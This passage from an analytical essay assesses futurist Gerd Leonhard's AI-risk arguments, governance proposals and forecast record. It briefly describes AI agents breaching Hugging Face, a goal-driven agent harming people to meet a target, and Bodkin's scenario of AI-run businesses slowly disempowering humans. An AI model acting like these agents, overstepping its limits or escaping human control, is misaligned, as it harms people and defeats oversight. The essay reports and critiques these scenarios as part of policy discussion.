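In his example, an agent whose only goal is to stop global warming cuts off oxygen because it does not understand what that would do to people. The example is poor because oxygen is not a greenhouse gas, so removing it would not serve the goal, and any capable model would have learned that people need to breathe. Russell's coffee machine is a better example because it does not depend on the machine being ignorant. A system could understand what people want and still not act on it if its training had given it a different goal. An agent that met an emissions target by shutting down power stations in January would also be easier to believe.

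The first steps of the argument are no longer hypothetical. A post that Leonhard shared on the day of the debate cites a case in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident shows agents can do damage their makers did not intend, but it was far from a disaster.

Leonhard nevertheless forecast a "major, disastrous AI event" within 6 to 12 months, such as a financial meltdown, an air traffic control crash or a failure of the energy grid. The 12 months end on 14 September 2027, more than nine months from now. The forecast is more specific than his claim that two decades will change people more than the last three centuries did, since he names a period, some likely sectors and a cause, misalignment. But he doesn't say how large a failure would count or why he chose those dates, and investigators may struggle to distinguish misalignment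 from an ordinary software fault. In the NZZ interview ten months earlier, he had used two of the same examples, finance and air traffic, but only to describe the sort of shock that would probably have to happen before people took the danger seriously.

He insists that he is "not a doomer". He told the Indian audience that security is a matter of survival for AI companies preparing for trillion-dollar flotations, because a major incident would doom their stock. This seems to conflict with his claim that they put market dominance first, but both can be true. A company has a strong reason to prevent a disaster that investigators would trace to it within weeks, but much less reason to prevent harm that builds up over years and comes from the whole industry.

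### Losing control slowly

The post Leonhard shared that day, written by Ron Bodkin, describes harm of this second kind. Leonhard calls it a must-read and "very astute" in *How AI Could End Humanity* (Leonhard, 2026). In Bodkin's scenario, chief executives, generals and presidents who do what AI suggests outcompete those who overrule it, and AI displaces workers throughout the economy. Businesses run by AI then outbid people for land, energy and water until the poorest can no longer afford to live, without any machine having to improve itself, escape or rebel.

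The last step is the most doubtful, because a government that can tax AI companies can also pay its citizens an income. The scenario works only if governments lose the power or the will to do so. Leonhard's call for citizens to own some of the AI would help, provided they got their shares while they still had political influence.

Bodkin's scenario is also a problem for one of Leonhard's own rules. In 2021 he wanted to keep humans "in the loop", with a person checking what the machine does, even where this is slower and more expensive. If companies that do this lose to companies that don't, none can safely go first, so the rule would have to bind every competitor, and probably every country.

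### Prohibitions and rights

The book's fifteen prohibitions are a first attempt at such rules, and Leonhard concedes that some may prove impractical or utopian. Several are clear enough to debate, such as the bans on making technology whose primary goal is addiction and on letting bots take over essential democratic functions. The thirteenth is harder to defend, because it forbids people to equip robots "to challenge our decisions". Most people would want a program to refuse to help its user build a weapon, but that refusal would challenge the user's decision.

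He also proposes five new human rights, which Leonhard (2017), in *Five new human rights for the Digital Age*, sets out with some limits:

- *To remain natural.* People could work, shop and use public services without putting technology on or inside their bodies.
- *To be inefficient*, where this "defines our basic humanness". A patient could see a doctor instead of using a cheaper digital diagnosis, and nobody could penalise her for it.
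- *To disconnect.* People could go offline and pause tracking, even if an employer or insurer would rather they didn't.
- *To be anonymous*, as long as this harms nobody. Leonhard accepts that online banking has to be an exception.
- *To employ people instead of machines.* Tax credits, or a tax on companies that replace many of their staff, would protect employers who choose people, and the tax could pay for retraining.

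The right to remain natural is the most useful, because it would relieve the pressure to accept implants. The right to employ people is different, because employers are already free to hire people and Leonhard wants a subsidy for those who do. In slides for a festival in Pisa in October 2019, Leonhard (2019) listed only three rights, leaving out anonymity and the employment of people. All five rights protect individuals from the ways others might use technology, but none would stop a laboratory from building AGI.

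### The ethics council

Leonhard wants a Global Digital Ethics Council (GDEC) to write the rules. The council would define the ground rules and "most basic and universal values" of a fully digitised society, according to a passage from the book that Leonhard (2019) quotes in *New podcast*. He wants the rules to be open enough not to hamper innovation but strong enough to protect people's humanness, "a compass, not a map". He separates ethics from religion, citing the Dalai Lama's call for a global secular ethics, so that people of any faith or none could agree to them.

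In January 2019, Leonhard proposed in *World Leaders at Davos Call for Global Rules on Technology* starting with national councils, then an EU-wide one and finally a global one. For the EU-wide council, Renner and Leonhard wanted scientists and researchers from across the political spectrum, as well as philosophers, authors and artists. It would keep a public debate going and publish recommendations for governments and business. These recommendations might later become the basis for international agreements.

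That is an advisory body, but Leonhard described a stronger one in Las Vegas. He said he had discussed with the European Commission a council that would review AI as it came to market, considering its purpose, its potential good and whether it should be allowed. A council that decides what companies may sell needs testing laboratories, legal authority and a way to hear appeals. Philosophers and artists can give advice, but they would need a large technical staff to make those decisions.

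He has never decided which of the two he wants. He also doesn't say who would appoint the global council, who would pay for it, how it would vote or what would happen to a country that ignored it. Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, raised a deeper problem at the Davos meeting he was celebrating, when she said that neither the American nor the Chinese approach would suit Europeans and that she had yet to see any global structure for dealing with these questions. Leonhard proposes starting with the least that countries can agree on, such as a ban on weapons that kill without human supervision. This approach is sensible, but it suits AGI poorly because the countries closest to building it have the most to give up.

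### A cap on chips

By the time of the NZZ interview, Leonhard's proposals were more concrete. He would allow AI as a tool but put "god-like" AI, meant to reinvent people or merge with them, under strict global rules. He suggested enforcing this with legal limits on the performance of the chips that make superintelligence possible. He compared this to a rule that, he said, bars civilian use of nuclear reactors that produce a certain kind of plutonium. He thought there was still time to regulate, but that it might run out by 2030 or even earlier.

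The nuclear comparison is imperfect because ordinary power reactors all produce plutonium. Countries keep them civilian mainly by letting international inspectors account for the material. The equivalent for AI would be inspectors who know where the chips are and what they are running. Developers can easily get round a limit on chip speed alone by connecting more of the slower chips. In October 2022 the United States barred the export of chips above certain performance levels to China. Nvidia then designed versions that complied, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained a leading model on about 2,000 of them.

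Better software is a bigger problem for the cap. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. If new methods halved the computing needed for a given result each year, after three years a fixed stock of chips could do what once took eight times as many. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities at the same level, and would soon be restricting chips that people use for ordinary work.

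But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments on chips, so a strict limit on total computing would slow the software as well. This supports limiting how much computing a laboratory can assemble more than limiting how fast each chip can run. Even a limit on total computing would only delay developers.

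A cap would do even less about the disaster Leonhard forecasts. An agent doesn't need to be superintelligent to bring down a power grid if the operator has given it the controls. In October 2026, Leonhard described giving agents authority over the grid, financial systems or weapons as "the peak of confusion". Banning operators from giving agents that authority would address the danger much more directly, and a national regulator could enforce the ban for grids and banks without waiting for a treaty.

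### How much steering already exists

Leonhard told Müller that any steering of AI was "completely" missing, while banks, transport, and oil and gas face strict regulation. This was wrong about Europe when he said it, because the EU's AI Act had banned certain uses since February 2025, including systems that infer emotions at work or in schools and the untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases. In 2021, Leonhard had asked for limits on commercial face and emotion recognition and said the European Commission was on the right track with its plans to regulate AI.

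Since August 2025 the Act has also covered the developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. At the time of the interview the Commission could not yet fine developers for breaking these rules, because that power began in August 2026.

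A narrower version of his complaint is correct. No international body can order a laboratory to stop its work. The Act regulates models that companies offer in Europe, but it does not ban building AGI or cap capability, and it exempts military systems. In the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are, President Trump brought technology executives together in September 2026 to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

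### Can governments agree?

In *Announcing my new film*, about the 2026 edition of "Look Up Now", Leonhard calls for a "Mission Control for Humanity" to decide what AI may do before anyone builds AGI. He thinks countries can agree on such limits because they have done so before. His examples are the limits on human cloning and genome editing, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

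These precedents show that governments can restrain a profitable or powerful technology, but each allowed for some failure. The nuclear treaty slowed the spread of the bomb, yet several more countries built one. A Chinese scientist edited human embryos despite the rules, and three children were born. If Leonhard is right that humanity gets no second chance with AGI, an agreement on it would have to work better than either. The Montreal Protocol is the most hopeful comparison, because industry could switch to substitutes. Intelligent assistance might serve as the substitute for AGI if it delivered most of the benefits companies expect from AGI.

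He also proposes a "Technocratic Oath", in which inventors promise that all their technology will benefit humanity and the planet. The oath would change little. OpenAI's engineers, for example, could take it and carry on as before, because the company's stated mission is already to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts, who assess the evidence on AI each year without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it. The panel resembles the advisory version of Leonhard's council, but with scientific assessment in place of ethics. Former presidents of the General Assembly convened a separate group, which wrote a report on governing the transition to AGI. David Wood, Leonhard's critic on enhancement, recommended the report in *Governance of the transition to AGI* on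 his blog, dw2 (2025), so he and Leonhard agree that AGI needs governing, though they disagree about transhumanism.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went further on 23 November 2026, when he asked member states at a summit in Barbados to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). This is more practical than Leonhard's council because it starts with tests and incident reports, which governments can agree on without first settling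 universal values. But it is only a request, and milder than what Leonhard wants, since a testing regime would not in itself forbid superintelligence.

A chip cap would be difficult to agree through the UN because it would need the support of governments that are asking for more chips. At the Barbados summit, participants asked for shared regional pools of processors so that poorer countries could have a basic level of computing power.

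Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, France had published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Its signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026), and it contains no deadlines or common risk limits. Unlike Leonhard's council, the Paris Call includes companies that build the most powerful models, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Renner and Leonhard had written in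 about 2018 that the chances of America or China joining voluntary measures were slim.

Leonhard still prefers the UN. He told Müller that it had lost relevance long before the United States stopped supporting the rules-based order, but that he saw no other institution that could take on the task. Perhaps, he said, the world must first rebuild it. That makes the problem harder, because amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and China. If those two were willing to rebuild the UN to restrain AI, they could sign a treaty on AI instead.

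In the meantime, Leonhard looks to Europe. His online presentation *2026* argues that the United States no longer offers the world a good future and that Europe must "take back tomorrow". Europe's main strength is its market, since it can set conditions for any company that wants to sell there. That gives it some influence over finished products, but much less over what American or Chinese laboratories build and use internally.

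He has a more modest role in mind for Switzerland. He told Müller that the country has two leading technical universities and could become a showcase for the good use of AI, but that it avoids taking strong positions because it fears for its ability to innovate and has deferred too much to the United States. He cites Denmark as the country to learn from because it plans to protect people's digital identity by law and support workers who lose their jobs to AI. A small country can adopt both measures on its own, though neither would slow the race for superintelligence.

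## How well have his forecasts held up, and what influence has he had?

In August 2026, shortly before the tenth anniversary of *Technology vs. Humanity*, Leonhard published a review of its forecasts, *Technology vs Humanity Gerd Leonhard Reality Check, 10 years*. Few professional futurists do this, and his review includes two failures. Leonhard (2026) explains that he had various AI models grade the forecasts, and that they often failed to distinguish his own from ones he had quoted. He calls the results "at least partly obfuscated" and promises an update.

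The method is also flawed because the models paraphrased his forecasts instead of quoting the book, and checked them against the world of 2026 even when he had given an earlier date. Some of the dates may come from a scenario, which describes what could happen rather than what the writer expects. Akman (2025), in *Gerd Leonhard (2020). Technology vs Humanity*, describes the eleventh chapter as a picture of life around 2030. Gabrielson (2016), in *Book review*, quotes a line about 2028, when "free will is only for the rich", and presents it as part of Leonhard's account of the future "if we get it wrong".

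### Four forecasts from the book

According to the audit, Leonhard forecast that AI would routinely outpace human scientists in discovery and research. The models rated this "MAJOR YES" and cited the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics (for neural networks) and chemistry (for the protein-folding program AlphaFold). But the prizes went to people who had built or used these tools, so they show that AI helps scientists, not that it outpaces them. AI's results in mathematics during 2026 are much better evidence, and the forecast now looks right for parts of that field. "Routinely" is too strong for science as a whole, where many discoveries depend on slow experiments.

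The models' grades were most generous for digital twins. Leonhard expected that by 2022 people would have personal clones in the cloud, called "HelloMe", which would simulate their conversation, emotions and thoughts. The models graded this "Spot on", but their evidence includes digital clones of employees shown at a trade fair in 2026, which copy voices and mannerisms but not thoughts. If a crude clone is enough, the forecast came true in 2016, when the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda trained a chatbot on a dead friend's text messages. Clones as good as the 2026 products arrived up to four years later than he predicted.

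He also expected brain implants and links between the brain and the cloud to start spreading worldwide by 2024. The models marked this "NOT REALLY", which is fair because the implants made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, are medical devices that restore movement or speech. Its first human trial began in 2024 and it had at least twelve participants by 2026. In the 2017 guide to the book, Leonhard expected implants that connect the brain to the internet "within 5-8 years", a period that ended in early 2025. But he told Simpleweb that doctors, lawyers and police would use brain-computer interfaces in about 15 years, so that forecast is still open.

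The fourth forecast was that by 2026 automation would have forced at least twelve countries to adopt a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen without conditions. The models rated it "TOO OPTIMISTIC / NOT YET". The forecast was wrong, because far fewer than twelve countries have one. However, Leonhard told Simpleweb that societies would face the question of a guaranteed income in around 20 years. That timeline is so much slower that the models may have graded a scenario or someone else's forecast.

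### Cars, drones and genomes

Leonhard then audited a keynote he gave to Mercedes-Benz's van division in Stuttgart in September 2016. In *Gerd Leonhard Keynote Mercedes Benz 2016 Audit Review* (2026), he again left the grading to AI tools, including Google's NotebookLM.

Leonhard had told the van makers that within five to seven years, computers might do all the driving in people's cars. That period ended in September 2023, and most drivers still drive themselves. NotebookLM still rated the forecast "Partially Hit", because Waymo's robotaxis now give more than 500,000 paid rides a week. It rated electric vehicles a "Major Hit" because they have grown to at least a quarter of new car sales. But Leonhard had specifically suggested that drivers might charge only once a month, and they still charge weekly or daily.

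Drone delivery was another "Major Hit". The companies Wing and Zipline have made over three million flights and deliveries between them, but carriers around the world handle more than 100 billion parcels a year. The audit gives no number or date to show how much drone delivery Leonhard expected. In all three cases the tool credited him with the general trend and treated the specifics as minor. Many people in 2016 expected more electric cars, so a forecaster earns credit mainly for the specifics.

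In "Technology vs. Humanity" (2016), Leonhard wrote that the price of sequencing a human genome was about $800 and "should quickly drop below $50". In early 2025 the sequencing company Ultima Genomics advertised a genome for $80, a tenth of the 2016 price. The price therefore halved about every 30 months after his forecast, much more slowly than in the period he used as evidence, when it halved every seven months.

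Leonhard did better at predicting how people use media. His forecast to Pellissier that people would struggle to disconnect by 2026 fits much of the world, though about two billion people are still offline. Australia, for example, has barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts since December 2025. His 2005 forecast about music was also good. By 2015, streaming was the largest source of income for the American recording industry, although CDs and record shops had survived. These are only two successes, but both concern a business he knew from the inside.

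### The computer and the brain

In the book, Leonhard credits Kurzweil with the forecast that a computer would match the brain's processing power before 2025, and adds only that he too thinks the moment is "not far off". Leonhard made a nearly identical forecast himself in January 2016. AI models fail to separate Kurzweil's forecast from Leonhard's comment in the book, and so did Bob Emmerson, whose review for IoT Now repeated the 2025 forecast without mentioning Kurzweil.

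By Leonhard's own figures, computers had matched the brain's processing power before he forecast that they would. His 2017 guide puts the brain at 10 quadrillion calculations per second, but China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer had already performed more than 33 quadrillion per second in 2013. Yet Leonhard wrote in *Technology vs. Humanity* that computers in 2016 "simply do not have the power". Other estimates of the brain's capacity are far higher or lower, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's activity a computer would have to copy.

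Processing power also reveals little about ability. Tianhe-2 could not hold a conversation, because nobody had written the software for it. Leonhard nevertheless conflated the two in December 2016, when he wrote in *The Coming Clash Between Man and Machine* that computing would soon surpass "the capabilities of a single human brain", a much bigger claim than surpassing its processing power (Leonhard, 2016).

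### Three hundred years

Leonhard's claim that humanity will change more in 20 years than in the previous 300 has ten years left to run. Progress in AI models has already borne out its premise that technology advances exponentially, but nobody can test the claim itself because he never said how to measure the change. If the measure is life expectancy, he will almost certainly be wrong, since the worldwide figure more than doubled in those 300 years, from about 30 to over 70, and is very unlikely to double again by 2036. He could easily be right if the measure is how much thinking people hand over to machines.

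He has also stretched the claim. His 2017 guide counts wearable devices among the technologies moving "inside of us", and suggests that the 300 years may swiftly become 3,000. His other forecasts about the power of technology are just as loose. In August 2016 Leonhard said there would be "literally no limits" within 25 to 40 years. Two years later, in a text that Danaylov (2018) reposted in *Gerd Leonhard on AI and Digital Ethics*, he expected "almost unlimited power in less than 20 years". Technology will always have some limits, so these forecasts can't be tested unless he names a particular limit he expects it to overcome.

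### What reviewers thought

Most reviewers liked the book. Gabrielson, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, loved it and filled her copy's margins with replies. She meant it as praise when she wrote that the prose "consists mainly of rhetorical questions" and that the book is not about providing answers. The association had booked Leonhard to speak at its congress that November, so it had an interest in promoting him.

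Emmerson had no such connection and began as a sceptic, because he thinks gurus' predictions tend to be pretentious and are often wrong. He changed his mind within minutes and called the book brilliant. He still asked who would set up Leonhard's ethics council, since Silicon Valley would be acting against its own business interests and the UN's record was "abysmal". On Goodreads, Jonathan Cook praised Leonhard for answering Silicon Valley's self-importance without becoming a Luddite, and called the book "a solid first stab". Akman's review of the Turkish translation appeared in an academic journal, but it is almost all summary.

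David Wood's review on his blog, dw2, is the most detailed and most critical, though he gave the book two cheers out of three. He praised its examples of accelerating change and its demand that people weigh a technology before adopting it. But he complained of many factual errors and guessed that Leonhard had produced the book in a rush.

Wood's best new example is virtual reality. Leonhard wrote that two minutes in a Mumbai bazaar are "a thousand times more intense" than anything the most advanced equipment could ever simulate. Wood replied that Leonhard should have followed his own advice about change that comes gradually, then suddenly. The criticism is fair, because Leonhard applies exponential reasoning to the technologies he fears and drops it when he wants to protect something human. Wood also objected to Leonhard calling birth from an artificial womb "utterly dehumanising". Several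 women at the London event told Wood they were unsure whether they would use one but wanted the option.

Little other sustained criticism of Leonhard exists. One of the bluntest assessments is on his own website. In March 2026 he published *How does Futurist Gerd Leonhard compare to Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis*, which he had asked Claude to write. It ranks him as "the least empirically grounded" of the three and credits Kurzweil with falsifiable predictions. Leonhard added a note that this was the AI's analysis and not his opinion. A chatbot's ranking is weak evidence, but his record on dated forecasts gives it some support.

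### Selling the warning

Leonhard's slogans suit executives, who may hear several speakers in a day and remember one line from each. In Dubai, Leonhard (2024) showed an IBM audience a slide that read "AI: Competence not Consciousness!" The slogan makes a real distinction, and a manager can repeat it at the next meeting.

But Leonhard seldom says what would prove his slogans wrong. "Gradually, then suddenly" fits a technology that is spreading slowly as well as one that has just taken off. "Hellven" fits any mixture of good and bad results. He also predicts that "everything that can be digitized" will be, but if something hasn't been digitised, he can always say that it can't be.

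Leonhard sometimes opens a talk with footage of the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, according to Raconteur's *Smart observations about the future*. Clarke says that a forecast that sounds reasonable will prove far too cautious, while an accurate one would sound absurd. This is a useful warning against timidity, but it also invites the audience to treat its doubts as a sign that the speaker is right, even though most forecasts that sound absurd are wrong.

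He also earns his living from the people he warns. His company, The Futures Agency, is a network of speakers, according to Gerd Leonhard's *Projects*. Socrates (2018) reported that he made a short film about AI with the telecoms company Telia Finland. *Gerd Leonhard's new 2026 Speaking Topic* (Leonhard, 2026) advertises a talk on the AI transition as "The #1 Keynote for 2026".

This gives him a reason to make change sound fast and urgent, since a company that expects slow change has less need of a futurist. It also gives him a reason to end on hope, because few clients will pay to hear that nothing can be done. Neither incentive shows that he is insincere, and he has criticised Google and Facebook for years, which probably does not help him win business from technology companies. But when his forecasts missed, they were mostly too early, which is the error these incentives would encourage.

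Leonhard's best defence is that public persuasion and research are different tasks. He told the interviewer Steven Umbrello in 2016 that he never meant the book to be "a complete, conclusive work". A campaigner who gets a board to ask whether it should build something has achieved his aim, even if he has discovered nothing new. Wood has come to a similar view of the futurist's job. In *2026 in memes*, Wood (2026) worries that futurists end up like Cassandra, whose true prophecies nobody believed, and wants them to look for ways to move people instead.

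The defence works for Leonhard's questions and values, but not for his dates. A van maker that had planned for driverless cars by 2023 would have wasted money, even if the speech had prompted useful thinking. Leonhard could keep the slogans but give each forecast a date and state what result would lead him to admit he was wrong.

### What influence he has had

Leonhard has reached many people, though the published figures are imprecise. Danaylov (2016), in *Gerd Leonhard on Technology vs Humanity*, credited him with 1,500 engagements and a combined audience of over a million by October 2016. A 2023 conference programme credited him with more than 1,700 events, which would mean only about 200 in the next seven years. That seems few for a busy speaker, even with a pandemic. Gerd Leonhard's *Technology versus Humanity* offers the book in ten languages.

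There is little evidence of his influence in education. Korea TESOL, an association of English teachers in South Korea, hosts the book's free preview on its website. The University of the Philippines has the book in its library, but that does not show that any college course uses it. Elon University in North Carolina quoted him among the experts in its 2026 report on AI and human resilience. He predicted there that most people would outsource both their thinking and their social lives to AI, and that "Democracy will die under these circumstances."

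His clearest influence is on discussion among futurists, including the transhumanists he opposes. In January 2026 he returned to London Futurists, Wood's group, to speak about whether the United States could still lead the way to a good future (Leonhard (2026), in *Take back tomorrow, Videos and Slides*). Nikola Danaylov, who runs a blog and podcast about the singularity, interviewed Leonhard for 80 minutes in 2016 and two years later welcomed him as a fellow traveller on ethics who might be further ahead than Danaylov was. The Daily Alternative, a British political site, used "hellven" in a headline in 2018 and quoted Leonhard on whether people will be "tool-makers or tool-made". These exchanges show that people in the field take him seriously, but not that he changed their minds.

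Nobody has shown that a law, treaty or public body came from his proposals. He talked with the European Commission about an ethics council, but this was only a conversation. In 2021 he praised the Commission's plans to regulate AI, which were already under way.

Similar ideas are not evidence of influence either. In June 2026 Leonhard (2026) wrote that his ten-year-old framework lined up "beautifully" with *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's text on AI. He sensibly called this synchronicity, since the Church had its own tradition to draw on. Pope Francis had criticised the "technocratic paradigm" in 2015, a year before *Technology vs. Humanity* came out. Wood now favours a global pause on new frontier models, which brings him closer to Leonhard than he was in 2016, but the enormous advances in AI since then could alone explain why he changed his mind.
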